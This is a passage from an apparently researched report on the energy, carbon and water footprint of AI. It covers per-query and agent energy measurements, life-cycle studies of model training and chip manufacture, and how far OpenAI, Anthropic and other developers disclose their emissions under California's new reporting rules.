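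Much of the difference in such gaps comes from batching, or handling several users' requests at once. To write an answer, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly, and each read can serve many requests almost as easily as one. Some tests, including the AI Energy Score run by researchers at the AI company Hugging Face, process one request at a time to make models easy to compare. A commercial service would rarely run that way, so these tests probably overstate the energy a simple query uses on a busy service.

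Most of the newer research concerns tasks harder than a simple query. Reasoning models write out long intermediate steps before they answer. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) compared models running on Nvidia's Blackwell chips with this extended thinking on and off. With it on, the models produced 21% to 75% more tokens (words or word fragments). The energy per token differed by less than 1%, so the extra energy came almost entirely from the extra length.

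*Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs across Benchmarks, Reasoning Modes* (2026) reports how much energy chips used when open-weight models solved problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. Among models that scored above 80%, a correct answer took 1.5 to 50 Wh, depending on the model and the hardware. That is 6 to 200 times Google's figure for the median prompt, even though it includes only the chips' energy. Most people don't ask chatbots contest problems, so the results show how much energy a demanding prompt can use rather than a typical one.

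The same measurements suggest that companies couldn't replace energy figures with a simpler measure. Ranking models by the number of tokens they produced gave the wrong order of energy use for 18% to 24% of pairs. The number of parameters was even less reliable.

Energy use is even harder to measure for agents, which are AI systems that work through a task in many steps, such as searching files, writing code, running it and correcting the errors. *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026), a review of the research, notes that a single request can set off many calls to a model, along with searches and other programs. It treats how to measure a whole agent task as an open question, and suggests that energy per successful task is a better measure than energy per token. If an agent uses little energy but fails, the user has to try again, which uses more energy.

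*Where Does the Energy Go?* reports that agent work used 63 times as much energy per token as ordinary requests did on fully loaded machines. Each agent task ran alone, so no other requests shared the energy used by the chips, which sat idle whenever the agent waited for another program to finish. The energy used at each step also generally rose as the task went on. A cloud company could fill the waiting time with other customers' requests, so the figure of 63 is more an indication of how much energy underused machines can waste than a multiplier for commercial agents. But an agent also produces far more tokens than a short answer does, and this takes more energy even on a busy machine.

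Token counts can be a misleading guide to energy use for agents as well. *Long Live the Librarian!* (2026) compared several agents that write software, and the one that processed the fewest tokens in total, HyperAgent, used the most energy.

### Images and video

None of the companies appears to have published a figure for generating an image or a video. The values Aczel and colleagues collected from other research are the best available substitute. In those values, a typical image uses 2.9 Wh, as much energy as 12 median Gemini prompts, and a long, high-resolution video clip uses up to 415 Wh, as much as about 1,700 prompts.

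| Request | Energy (Wh) | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini text prompt, May 2025 | 0.24 | Chips, hosts, idle machines and overhead |
| Average ChatGPT query, June 2025 | 0.34 | Not stated |
| Prompt to Llama 3.1 70B, two methods | 0.28–1.7 | Varies with the method |
| Correct answer to a contest math problem, open-weight models | 1.5–50 | Chips only |
| Typical AI image | 2.9 | Estimate from other research |
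| Long, high-resolution AI video | up to 415 | Upper end of other research |

These figures come from different years, machines and measurement boundaries, so small differences between the rows aren't meaningful, but the overall range is wide enough to be. A user who asks Gemini ten short questions a day for a year would use about 0.9 kWh, roughly the energy needed to generate two of the most demanding videos.

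### From one query to a yearly total

Keegan's *Here's how much power and water ChatGPT might be using per month* multiplies Altman's per-query figure by the number of queries. At 0.34 Wh each, the 2.5 billion daily ChatGPT requests estimated by Aczel and colleagues would use about 310 GWh a year. By this calculation, ChatGPT's yearly use would be less than 1% of the 42,416 GWh that Google's data centers used in 2025.

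The calculation is correct only if 0.34 Wh is a true mean that covers every kind of request in the count. If it describes typical text queries instead, a small number of demanding requests could overturn the result:

| Assumption about 2.5 billion daily requests | Electricity per year (GWh) | Compared with Google's data centers |
|---|---|---|
| All use 0.34 Wh | 310 | 0.7% |
| 1 in 100 uses 50 Wh | 760 | 1.8% |
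| 1 in 1,000 uses 415 Wh | 690 | 1.6% |

The higher values are the upper ends of the ranges for contest math and video, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how common such requests are. In either case, a change affecting 1% of requests or fewer more than doubles the total. The total would still be small compared with Google's, but it would cover only everyday use of ChatGPT. It would exclude training new models and the use of OpenAI's models in other companies' products. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs across Benchmarks, Reasoning Modes* cites Google's figures from 2022, in which training accounted for around two-fifths of the company's machine-learning energy use.

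Even this rough calculation is impossible for Gemini without a daily count of prompts. But people would have had to send about 484 billion median prompts a day, or around 60 for every person on Earth, to use all the electricity that Google's data centers used in 2025. They plainly sent far fewer, so short text prompts to the Gemini app must account for a small part of Google's electricity use.

AI as a whole may account for more than a small part of the 42,416 GWh, which also powered AI answers in Search, image and video generation, the training of Gemini, and AI systems that other companies run on Google's computers. The energy of a median prompt can't be used to work out how much went to each. AI's total energy use may not be falling despite the 33-fold improvement, because the number and kind of requests also changed, and Brandt linked the 37% rise in Google's electricity use to demand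 for AI.

Google could resolve much of this with data it already has. Its method adds up the energy used by every machine assigned to each Gemini model, then divides by the number of prompts, so Google must know the total for the Gemini app. Prompt counts may be commercially sensitive, but Google could publish the energy total without revealing them. Rivals would need the mean energy per prompt to calculate the number of prompts, and that mean is not public.

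## What has been published about training a model and making its hardware?

Google's figure for a Gemini prompt includes a small amount for making the hardware and nothing for training the model. A few other publications partly fill this gap. Mistral has published a life-cycle assessment of one of its models, Google has published one covering its AI chips, and several developers of open-weight models have reported emissions from training. All of these models are well behind the leading models of late 2026.

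### What a life-cycle assessment counts

A life-cycle assessment starts with a functional unit, the product or service whose footprint it will measure. For AI, this could be a trained model, an answered query or an hour of computing. The analyst then decides which stages to include, lists the materials, energy and waste at each stage, converts the list into effects such as warming, and checks which gaps in the data could change the result. These steps come from the international standards ISO 14040 and 14044.

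Fernandez, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of ML Resource Utilization Requires Model Life Cycle Assessment*, argue that AI research has mostly measured one stage at a time, such as a single training run or a single query. Such measurements can't show whether using fewer resources at one stage means using more at another. A reasoning model, for example, may need less specialized training but more energy for each answer.

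| Stage | What it includes | What shares its footprint |
|---|---|---|
| Raw materials and manufacture | Mining, chip factories, server assembly, transport | All the work a machine does before it retires |
| Buildings | Construction of the data center, with its power and cooling equipment | Several generations of machines |
| Training | Data preparation, experiments, failed runs, the final run | Every query the model ever answers |
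| Use | Electricity and water for answering queries | The queries a machine handles together |
| Disposal | Dismantling, recycling, waste | All the work the machine did |

To find the footprint of one query, Fernandez and colleagues add its own running cost to its share of the hardware and its share of the training:

footprint per query = running the query + manufacturing × (machine time used ÷ machine's working life) + (experiments + training) ÷ all queries the model ever answers

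Published studies assume that a server lasts four, six or ten years, so their hourly figures for hardware emissions can differ by a factor of 2.5 for the same machine. If making a server emits 3,000 kilograms of CO₂e, each hour of use accounts for 86 grams over a four-year life, 57 grams over six years and 34 grams over ten. Fernandez and colleagues call the best way of dividing hardware emissions an open research problem. Training emissions are even harder to divide, because nobody knows how many queries a model will answer until its developer retires it.

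### Mistral's study of Large 2

Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) is probably the fullest account a commercial developer has given of one model's footprint. It covers Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters according to *French AI startup discloses full lifecycle consumption and emissions*. Mistral carried out the study with the climate consultancy Carbone 4 and ADEME, the French government's ecological transition agency, using a method from the French standards body AFNOR. Two other consultancies, Resilio and Hubblo, reviewed the study.

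| Mistral Large 2 | Training and 18 months of use | One 400-token response |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon (CO₂e) | 20,400 metric tons | 1.14 grams |
| Water consumed | 281 million liters | 45 milliliters |
| Materials (antimony equivalent) | 660 kilograms | 0.16 milligrams |

A 400-token response is roughly 300 words. The last row shows how much the model's hardware and energy deplete the world's metals and minerals, weighted by scarcity and expressed as an amount of antimony, a scarce metal. On this scale, a kilogram of gold counts as 2.35 kilograms of antimony and a kilogram of copper as less than a milligram, so Large 2's total is equivalent to extracting about 280 kilograms of gold. The measure doesn't include pollution from the mines. The study has no figure for land.

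Mistral's study covers the manufacture of servers as well as the electricity for AI chips, ordinary processors and cooling. It uses location-based emissions, and its per-response figures leave out users' own devices. According to Carbone 4's *A New Milestone for Environmental Transparency in Generative AI*, electricity for training and use was the main source of emissions, but hardware also accounted for a significant share. Mistral approximated the hardware's share because no reliable inventory existed for the manufacture of AI chips, and it calls the whole study "a first approximation".

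Mistral counts 18 months of use up to January 2025, but it released Large 2 only six months before that, in July 2024. The 18 months may include development or earlier models.

Mistral also didn't publish how the totals divide between training and use, but its per-response figures limit how much use could account for. At 0.16 milligrams of materials per response, 660 kilograms would cover at most 4.1 billion responses, even if training had needed no materials. Those responses would have emitted about 4,700 tons of CO₂e, less than a quarter of the 20,400 tons. If the per-response figures are typical of the whole period, training and other development therefore account for at least three-quarters of the emissions.

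Mistral proposes that developers report the total impact of training, the impact of each additional response, and the ratio of the impact of use to that of the whole life cycle. It suggests making the first two mandatory and publication of the ratio optional. But without the ratio or a count of responses, readers can't tell how much of training's impact to add to each response.

### Why Mistral's response looks so much worse than Google's prompt

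Mistral's carbon figure per response is 38 times Google's figure for the median Gemini prompt, and its water figure is about 170 times Google's. Much of the difference comes from how the two companies calculate their figures.

Google used market-based emissions, while Mistral used location-based ones. Using the location-based figure for Gemini, 0.09 grams, reduces the carbon gap from 38-fold to 13-fold. Google's water figure covers only on-site use, whereas Mistral's covers the life cycle, which should include power plants and chip factories. Adding the 1.4 milliliters that power plants could consume for a Gemini prompt reduces the water gap to 27-fold. Fernandez and colleagues likewise found that estimates of AI's water use differed by orders of magnitude, partly because some included power-plant water and others didn't.

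The remaining gap doesn't show that Gemini is 13 times as efficient. Mistral measured a response of fixed length from its assistant, Le Chat, while Google measured the median prompt and didn't give its length. A fairly small model may have answered Google's median prompt, which matters because Mistral found that a model's footprint grows roughly in proportion to its size. The dates matter too, because Google's energy per prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, and Mistral's data run only to January. Mistral gave no energy figure for a response, so readers can't separate the efficiency of the computing from the carbon intensity of the grid.

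### How training's share depends on use

Mistral's numbers allow a rough estimate of how much training would add to its per-response figure, assuming that training and development emitted 16,000 tons, close to the minimum calculated above, and that each response emits another 1.14 grams.

| Responses over the model's life | Training per response (grams) | Running the response (grams) | Training's share of the total |
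|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 16 | 1.14 | 93% |
| 10 billion | 1.6 | 1.14 | 58% |
| 100 billion | 0.16 | 1.14 | 12% |
| 1 trillion | 0.016 | 1.14 | 1% |

The two parts are equal at about 14 billion responses. ChatGPT would pass that number in six days at the 2.5 billion requests a day that Aczel and colleagues assumed, and would reach a trillion in 400 days. Leaving training out of the per-query figure may change little for a popular chatbot, but it could hide most of the footprint of a model that has few users or that its developer replaces after a few months.

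Aczel and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of AI's energy consumption to the use of models. For use to make up the same share of emissions in this example, the model would have to answer between 56 and 126 billion requests. Far fewer people use Mistral's assistant than ChatGPT, so an industry average may be a poor guide to any one model.

### What developers count as training

In its documentation for Llama 4, a family of open-weight models released in 2025, Meta reported training emissions of 1,999 tons by the location-based method and zero by the market-based method. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, which scores the company's openness, quotes these figures. They cover two models, Scout and Maverick, which took 7.38 million GPU-hours to train. A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one GPU, the kind of chip that most developers use for AI.

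Meta gives no energy total or water figure for Llama 4. It lists 700 watts for each chip, which implies a total of about 5.2 GWh. That is probably too low, because 700 watts is the chip's maximum power and excludes the rest of the server. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) measured the same type of chip and added estimates for servers and cooling. Their figures for the base training of their largest model work out to about 1.35 kWh per GPU-hour. At that rate, Llama 4 would have used about 10 GWh.

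Meta's total also omits Llama 4 Behemoth, a much larger model that Meta used as a teacher for Scout and Maverick. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations for each active parameter and each token of data. Behemoth has 288 billion active parameters, and Meta reports a training mixture of more than 30 trillion tokens and a speed of 390 trillion operations per second on each GPU. These figures imply about 37 million GPU-hours, five times the number for Scout and Maverick combined. The estimate is rough, since Meta may have trained Behemoth on less data or stopped early. Meta says Scout and Maverick owe their quality partly to Behemoth, and if so, some of Behemoth's footprint belongs to them.

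#### Experiments and failed runs

A developer tries many designs and data mixtures before the final training run. Morrison and two colleagues counted this work for Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. Two of the three researchers work at the institute.

| Olmo 3 | Carbon (metric tons CO₂e) | Water (million liters) |
|---|---|---|
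| Final training runs | 647 | 2.5 |
| Experiments and failed runs | 2,757 | 10.7 |
| Generating artificial training data | 675 | 2.6 |
| Making the hardware | 172 | 0.04 |
| Total | 4,251 | 15.9 |

The final runs account for only 15% of the emissions. Excluding the generation of training data, experiments and failed runs used 82% of the GPU-hours, up from about half for the institute's earlier models. Morrison and colleagues attribute the rise to the number of stages that training now involves, each with its own experiments. Power plants used all the water except what went into making the hardware, because the main data center cools its machines with a closed loop that evaporates no water.

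Large companies may have a similar ratio. Morrison and colleagues cite an estimate by Denain and Wu of Epoch AI, based on financial disclosures, that final training runs took 10% to 23% of research computing budgets at three major AI companies. By that estimate, a company that reported only the final run would leave out about three-quarters to nine-tenths of the computing behind its models.

Including experiments in a published footprint can make an open developer look worse than a less open one. Olmo 3's final runs took a fifth as many GPU-hours as Llama 4's, yet its published footprint is more than twice as large, mainly because Morrison and colleagues included the experiments and Meta did not.

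Reasoning increases the energy used to train a model as well as to answer each question. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo has a reasoning version, Think, and an ordinary one, Instruct. After the training they shared, finishing Think took 17 times as much energy as finishing Instruct. Most of the energy used to finish Think went into generating practice answers, averaging more than 10,000 tokens each, for a program to check.

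But the training that the two versions share emitted about 500 tons, against 33 tons for finishing Think and 2 tons for finishing Instruct. If each version is assigned half of the shared emissions, Think's footprint is only 12% larger than Instruct's. The 17-fold gap in finishing emissions is more useful to a developer deciding whether to add a reasoning version to an existing model, while the 12% gap is more useful to a reader comparing the two finished products.

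#### The same training on different grids

*Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré, 2026) estimates that training Lucie, a French model with 7 billion parameters, caused 21 tons of emissions, including a share of those from making the hardware. The training took 574,564 GPU-hours, about 5% of the yearly work of the newest part of Jean Zay, a public supercomputer, so the paper assigns Lucie 5% of that part's yearly emissions.

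Lucie's footprint is small mainly because French electricity, most of it nuclear, emits about 22 grams of CO₂e per kilowatt-hour. The Texas grid that supplied Olmo's main data center emits 332 grams. The same training on Texas electricity would have emitted about 180 tons, nearly nine times as much. This is a good reason for developers to publish energy use as well as carbon emissions.

Léobet and colleagues assign Lucie 76,000 liters of water, which is 5% of what the entire supercomputer evaporates. But Lucie used 5% of only one part of the machine, and that part draws just under half of the electricity. If water use is proportional to electricity use, Lucie's share is about 36,000 liters. The water used by French power plants, which they left for a later version of the study, would add about 450,000 liters, far more than this error.

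#### Who else reports training

| Model | Published carbon (metric tons CO₂e) | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Lucie 7B | 21 | Training and a share of hardware, on French electricity |
| Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | 1,999 | Main training, electricity only |
| Olmo 3 | 4,251 | All development, artificial data and hardware |
| Mistral Large 2 | 20,400 | Training, 18 months of use and hardware |

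Morrison and colleagues note that most developers report no environmental data for training. Among those that do, the paper singles out the researchers behind BLOOM, a 2022 open model, for also counting hardware manufacture and the power used by idle machines. Google's 2024 report on its open Gemma models gave one emissions figure for main training, with no breakdown by model or stage. None of the examples Morrison and colleagues give is Chinese, but they don't present the list as complete, so it doesn't show that Chinese developers publish nothing.

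Nobody can reliably estimate the training footprint of one of the most advanced models, such as GPT-5, by scaling up the figures for Lucie or Olmo without knowing how many GPU-hours its training took, how many experiments came before it, and where the computers were.

### Making AI chips

In *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* (2025), Schneider, Xu and colleagues, all of whom work at Google, published what they describe as the first figures for the manufacturing emissions of any specialized AI chip. They studied five versions of Google's own chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU).

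Their functional unit is one AI computer, made up of several TPUs and the host server that sends them work. They measured the power use of these computers across Google's data centers and assumed a working life of six years. For manufacturing, they combined Google's confidential design data with a detailed model of how factories make chips. The assessment runs from raw materials to disposal and includes data center construction, but not racks, network equipment or separate storage. The table gives their results per chip, including each chip's share of the host.

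| Chip | Making and housing it (kg CO₂e) | Running it for six years, market-based (kg) | Running it for six years, location-based (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v4i (2020) | 386 | 1,166 | 3,137 |
| TPU v4 (2020) | 693 | 2,301 | 6,187 |
| TPU v5e (2023) | 402 | 1,154 | 3,104 |
| TPU v5p (2023) | 1,101 | 4,288 | 11,532 |
| TPU v6e (2024) | 692 | 2,141 | 5,759 |

Making and housing the chips accounts for 20% to 26% of the total if Google takes credit for its clean-power contracts, and about 10% if it doesn't. Schneider and colleagues also tried hourly matching on the same grid and estimated that running a TPU v6e emits 3,305 kilograms over six years, 54% more than the market-based figure.

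The manufacturing results suggest that earlier studies underestimated hardware emissions. Several used a placeholder of 150 kilograms per GPU, but making and transporting a TPU emitted 208 to 585 kilograms. Memory accounts for nearly two-fifths of manufacturing emissions on average, and newer chips need more of it. Nvidia has published a carbon footprint of 164 kilograms for its H100 chip, so the 2026 statement by Morrison and colleagues that GPU makers still disclosed nothing about manufacturing is no longer quite true. Léobet and colleagues used Nvidia's figure but warn that its scope is partial.

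Manufacturing makes up a much larger share of emissions on a clean grid. Together with small amounts from leaked refrigerant and diesel, it accounts for 46% of the yearly emissions of Jean Zay's newest part, even though Léobet and colleagues spread the emissions from making the servers over ten years. If they were spread over four years, the lifetime that Morrison and colleagues assumed, the share would be 58%.

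#### Carbon per calculation

Schneider and colleagues also divided each chip's emissions by the number of calculations it performed. On this measure, TPU v6e emits a third as much as TPU v4i. *AI infrastructure efficiency* (Huang and Patterson, 2026) extended the work to Ironwood, Google's seventh-generation TPU, and found that it emits 3.7 times less per calculation than TPU v5p.

The measure depends on both the design of the chips and how busy they are. Emissions per calculation for TPU v5e fell 43% in 15 months, mainly because Google kept the same chips busier. Huang and Patterson state that their results do not measure any model's emissions or fully account for Google's AI emissions.

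Anyone who knows how many calculations it took to train a model can use the measure to estimate its emissions. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) does this for GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. The paper's own numbers give 83 metric tons, but it confuses grams with tons and reports about 83 million, which would exceed Amazon's entire footprint for 2025. Google could make the same estimate for Gemini, and readers would learn more about the company's AI footprint from that than from another improvement in emissions per calculation.

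### Cooling over a data center's whole life

*Using Life Cycle Assessment to Drive Innovation for Sustainable Cool Clouds*, a Microsoft study by Alissa, Nick and colleagues published in *Nature*, compared four ways of cooling servers. Air cooling blows air over the chips. With cold plates, liquid flows through a flat container on top of each chip. In one-phase immersion, servers sit in a tank of circulating fluid, and in two-phase immersion, the fluid boils as it absorbs heat and then condenses.

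The study covers chips, servers, buildings and the power grid, from raw materials to disposal, and took more than two years. Some suppliers declined to provide data, so the researchers developed formulas to estimate what was missing. Microsoft says the three liquid cooling methods cut emissions by 15% to 21%, energy demand by 15% to 20% and water consumption by 31% to 52% compared with air cooling. The water figure includes water used by power plants and factories, which a WUE leaves out.

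Switching from a typical grid to fully renewable power cut emissions by 85% to 90% with any of the four cooling methods. The choice of power therefore affects carbon emissions far more than the choice of cooling, which supports Guterres's decision to ask for renewable power as well as disclosure.

The results apply to ordinary processors, and Microsoft said a study of AI chips would follow. They are also percentages that depend on design assumptions, so readers can't use them to calculate the footprint of an actual Microsoft data center. Microsoft has since installed cold plates but doesn't use immersion. Two-phase immersion could reduce carbon emissions, energy use and water use, but its fluids currently contain PFAS, a group of chemicals that regulators in Europe and the United States are scrutinizing. A company could report all three of the footprints Guterres named without revealing that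 its cooling fluids contain PFAS.

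## What do OpenAI, Anthropic and other model developers disclose?

Most model developers publish much less about their footprints than the cloud companies that rent computers to them. By August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed no greenhouse gas emissions, made no net-zero pledge and published no sustainability report, according to Bloomberg's *AI giants are quiet on climate in sign of post-ESG Wall Street* (Raimonde and Maxwell, 2026). In mid-November, Marketplace's *How much is AI contributing to climate change?* (2026) reported that neither company had still issued a carbon report before that month's filing deadline in California.

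The table shows what six developers had published by early December 2026. A dash means that no such publication has come to light.

| Developer | Sustainability report | Carbon figure | Water figure | Climate or clean-power goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | — | — | Average query | — |
| Anthropic | — | — | — | — |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | — | — | — | — |
| Mistral | — | One model | One model | — |
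| DeepSeek | — | — | — | — |
| Alibaba | Yearly | Whole group | Whole group | Carbon-neutral operations by 2030 |

Alibaba publishes more than the others, probably because it is also a large listed company with its own data centers. In 2021 it pledged to make its operations carbon neutral and to run its cloud business entirely on clean energy by 2030, and it has since signed the AI pledge at COP31. But its totals cover online shopping and deliveries as well as its Qwen models, so, like Google's and Amazon's, they don't show the environmental cost of AI separately.

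Mistral's life-cycle study covers one model, not the whole company. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, has published computing time instead of a footprint. Its technical report on V3, a model from December 2024, gives a total of 2.788 million GPU-hours for training, excluding earlier research and experiments. At the 1.35 kWh per GPU-hour implied by the Olmo measurements, that would be about 3.8 GWh. Generating that much electricity would emit about 1,600 tons of CO₂e on the world-average grid, and rather more on China's. The GPU-hours figure allows a rough estimate for V3 that nobody can make for GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude models.

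The only footprint figures OpenAI has published appear to be Altman's, for the energy and water an average query uses. When Raimonde and Maxwell asked about emissions, a spokesperson said OpenAI had a sustainability steering committee. The spokesperson also pointed to the company's Stargate Community commitment, which promises to build data centers in ways that benefit nearby residents, including by minimizing water use and protecting local ecosystems. Neither answer included a figure that people living near a data center could check.

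Anthropic's promises are also about particular sites, and mostly about electricity bills. In early 2026 it promised to cover any increase in consumers' electricity prices caused by its data centers and to pay for the grid upgrades they need. Briefly's *Anthropic says its datacenters won't spike your leccy bill*, a summary of an article in The Register, names three sites: Mitchell County in Texas, Niagara County in New York, and southeast Louisiana. Anthropic's *Covering electricity price increases* also promises water-efficient cooling. The company makes these commitments directly only where it works with partners to develop data centers for its own use. For leased capacity in existing data centers, it is "exploring further ways" to address its effect on prices.

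Anthropic has also joined Frontier, a coalition of companies that pay to remove carbon dioxide from the air. Mullick (2026) reported in *Anthropic joins Big Tech climate coalition* that the members together pledged another $915 million when Anthropic joined in June 2026. Without an emissions total for Anthropic, outsiders can't tell whether its share will pay to remove most of its emissions or almost none.

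SpaceXAI belongs to the rocket company SpaceX, which did not answer Bloomberg's request for comment. Gas turbines power its Colossus data centers around Memphis, Tennessee, and in August some of the turbines lacked clean-air permits.

### The California filings

California required companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in revenue to report their Scope 1 and 2 emissions by November 10, 2026. The rule covers about 2,500 companies, and Marketplace says they include the big AI developers.

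No public copy of a filing by OpenAI or Anthropic has been found, nor any news report of what one contains. Either company may still have met the deadline, since both had been preparing for it. Anthropic told Raimonde and Maxwell that it was working with Watershed, a carbon accounting company, to measure its company-wide footprint and comply with the law. OpenAI said it was coordinating with its data-center partners. Anthropic had hired a sustainability specialist from Salesforce and advertised for a director of infrastructure and energy accounting, while OpenAI was looking for a head of environmental and social reporting. Companies don't usually create such jobs for a single form, so fuller reports may follow.

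Nearly everything OpenAI and Anthropic do is AI, so a complete company total for either would be close to its total for AI, a figure that Google and Microsoft don't publish for their own AI work. Marketplace's *California wants receipts on AI’s impact on climate change* (2026) compares the new state reports to receipts, but these reports may leave out most of the environmental impact of a developer that rents its computers.

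### Why rented computing can disappear from a report

The imaginary data center from earlier sections shows how. Its electricity causes 4,800 tons of emissions a year, its diesel generators emit 50 tons, and making its new servers emitted 3,000, for a total of 7,850. Suppose a single developer uses all the computing. The emissions stay the same whatever the contract looks like, but the contract determines which scope they fall under in the developer's accounts:

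| What the developer does | Scope 1 (tons) | Scope 2 (tons) | Scope 3 (tons) | Scopes 1 and 2 together (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys computing as a service | 0 | 0 | 7,850 | 0 |
| Puts its own servers in a rented building | 0 | 4,000 | 3,850 | 4,000 |
| Runs the whole site on grid power | 50 | 4,800 | 3,000 | 4,850 |
| Runs the whole site on its own gas plant | 4,850 | 0 | 3,000 | 4,850 |

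In the first row, a cloud company owns the servers and pays the electricity bill. The developer is buying a service, so all 7,850 tons are a supplier's emissions. The second row follows Google's practice for space it rents, so only the power for the developer's own computers (10 million of the 12 million kWh) counts as Scope 2. The last row assumes that the gas plant emits as much per kilowatt-hour as the grid, and ignores gas that leaks from wells and pipelines.

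A developer that buys all its computing as a service would still have offices. If these used 500,000 kWh a year on the same grid, they would add 200 tons to its Scope 2 emissions. Its California report would accurately show only 200 tons of its 8,050-ton footprint, or 2.5%.

Raimonde and Maxwell found that OpenAI and Anthropic might both be able to treat the data centers where they rent computing as suppliers, and so put off reporting most of their emissions until California's Scope 3 reports were due to begin in 2027. A federal appeals court has since blocked those reports, hours before the first were due in November. Unless the state gets the ruling reversed, developers that classify their data centers this way may never have to report those emissions in California.

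In the first row, the cloud company reports the emissions from the same electricity under its own Scope 2. This overlap is deliberate and leads to double counting only if someone adds the two companies' totals together. The emissions are on record, but the cloud company's report doesn't name its tenants, so a reader of Amazon's or Microsoft's report can't tell which part belongs to Anthropic or OpenAI.

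The problem is worse if the landlord publishes nothing, and Marketplace notes that some big data-center companies had no carbon report either. The 4,000 tons can also be missing from both companies' Scope 1 and 2 reports. A landlord may leave the electricity for a tenant's servers out of its Scope 2 because the tenant controls them, while the tenant counts the whole arrangement as a purchased service.

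Water and land have no reporting scopes, so a tenant has no standard line for reporting the water that its landlord's cooling towers evaporate. The California reports cover only greenhouse gases.

#### How much Anthropic rents

Anthropic reported $895.4 billion in commitments to pay for computing in an amended version of its prospectus, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, and at that rate it would take more than 13 years for its revenue to add up to that amount.

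Some of the deals appear in the accounts of the companies that sell the computing. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the investment newsletter capefearadvisors, traced several of them and found that the largest are the hardest to see. Anthropic's deal with Google reportedly covers up to a million of Google's chips and more than a gigawatt of power, and its deal with Amazon is reportedly worth nearly $100 billion. Google's and Amazon's filings include these deals only in larger totals. SpaceX's prospectus gives the terms of a smaller deal, worth $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, for capacity in two groups of data centers.

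A gigawatt used around the clock is 8.8 TWh a year, a fifth of what Google used in 2025. At the average emissions rate of the grids Google uses, that would produce about 3 million tons of CO₂e. Actual emissions would be lower while Google is still installing the chips and whenever they run below full power. If Anthropic files an emissions total, a figure of a few thousand tons would almost certainly mean that it had counted its offices and left out its rented computing, while a figure in the millions would mean that it had counted at least some of its data centers.

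The SpaceX deal makes it harder to assign both carbon and blame. If SpaceX runs the turbines at Colossus, their exhaust counts towards SpaceX's Scope 1 emissions, along with its rocket fuel. It also counts towards Anthropic's Scope 3 emissions to the extent that Anthropic uses the computers. Climate Power's *Anthropic Is Now a Worse-Polluting Data Center Company Than Elon Musk* (2026) uses the campaign group's own tracker to compare the two companies' air pollution, and ranks Anthropic as the worse polluter. Such a ranking depends heavily on which company the tracker holds responsible for a shared site and for unfinished plants, and air pollution isn't a substitute for a carbon total. Without figures from either company, though, the public has to rely on campaigners' estimates.

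### What changes when a developer controls the site

*The Climate Question Hanging Over Anthropic's IPO* (Worland, 2026) reports that Anthropic has so far relied mostly on data centers that other companies built, but now plans to move toward dedicated ones of its own. Some of these will have on-site gas-fired power plants, according to *AI Giant Anthropic Tells Wall Street It Needs Gas—and Pipelines* (2026) in Marcellus Drilling News, a trade publication that welcomed the news on behalf of gas drillers.

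The first large purchase came in September 2026, when Anthropic reportedly signed a $3.4 billion deal with a Texas company, OnePWR Solutions, for gas-fired engines to power data centers (Yoder, 2026, in *Even the 'good guys' of AI are locking in fossil fuels*). Hong (2026), in *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers*, called it the largest acquisition of power-generation equipment by an AI company.

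How the engines' emissions are counted depends on who runs them, as with the gas plant planned for the Goodnight campus in Texas. If Anthropic runs them, its Scope 1 emissions, probably tiny today, would rise steeply, and it would move from the first row of the table toward the last.

Part of such a rise would come only from the change in accounting. In the example, a developer that stops renting and takes over the same building goes from 0 to 4,850 tons in Scopes 1 and 2, although the building hasn't changed. Reporting all three scopes in both years avoids giving the wrong impression, because the total stays at 7,850 tons. If the new site burns more gas than the old site's grid did, the total will show the increase.

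It isn't always clear who controls a data center, either. Anthropic is building the Texas and New York sites with Fluidstack, a data-center company. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol lets a company decide which emissions count as its own based on who operates a site, who controls it financially, or how large a share each partner owns. Two developers with identical contracts could report quite different Scope 1 and 2 totals, so readers need to know which rule each one used.

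A developer that runs its own site has one less obstacle to reporting, because it has the electricity and water meters and doesn't need to ask a landlord for the readings.

### What investors learn from a prospectus

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated October 26, discusses energy at length as something that might run short. American companies file this document before selling shares to the public. Heatmap News' *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Is Worried About Data Center Power* (2026) counted 14 uses of "energy" in the risk section and four of "climate" or "climate change". In that section, Anthropic warns that "delays in securing energy, water, and other critical services" could hold back new computing capacity. It also lists labor shortages, slow permits, tariffs and financing problems that could delay the power plants and transmission lines it depends on.

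In a passage on environmental and social standards, Anthropic tells investors that it may face "increased scrutiny" from the investment community and the places where it operates. This comes closest to Guterres's concern about neighbors, but Anthropic treats local opposition as a business risk rather than a reason to publish local water use.

This emphasis is normal for a prospectus, which is meant to warn investors about what could reduce the value of their shares. The risk of a drought closing a data center matters for that purpose, but the harm a data center does by worsening a drought matters mainly if it leads to lawsuits or protests. A company can describe its power supply in detail and satisfy the rules without disclosing its emissions. Worland and Yoder both wrote about the offering after Anthropic had amended its prospectus, and both found that the company said little about climate.

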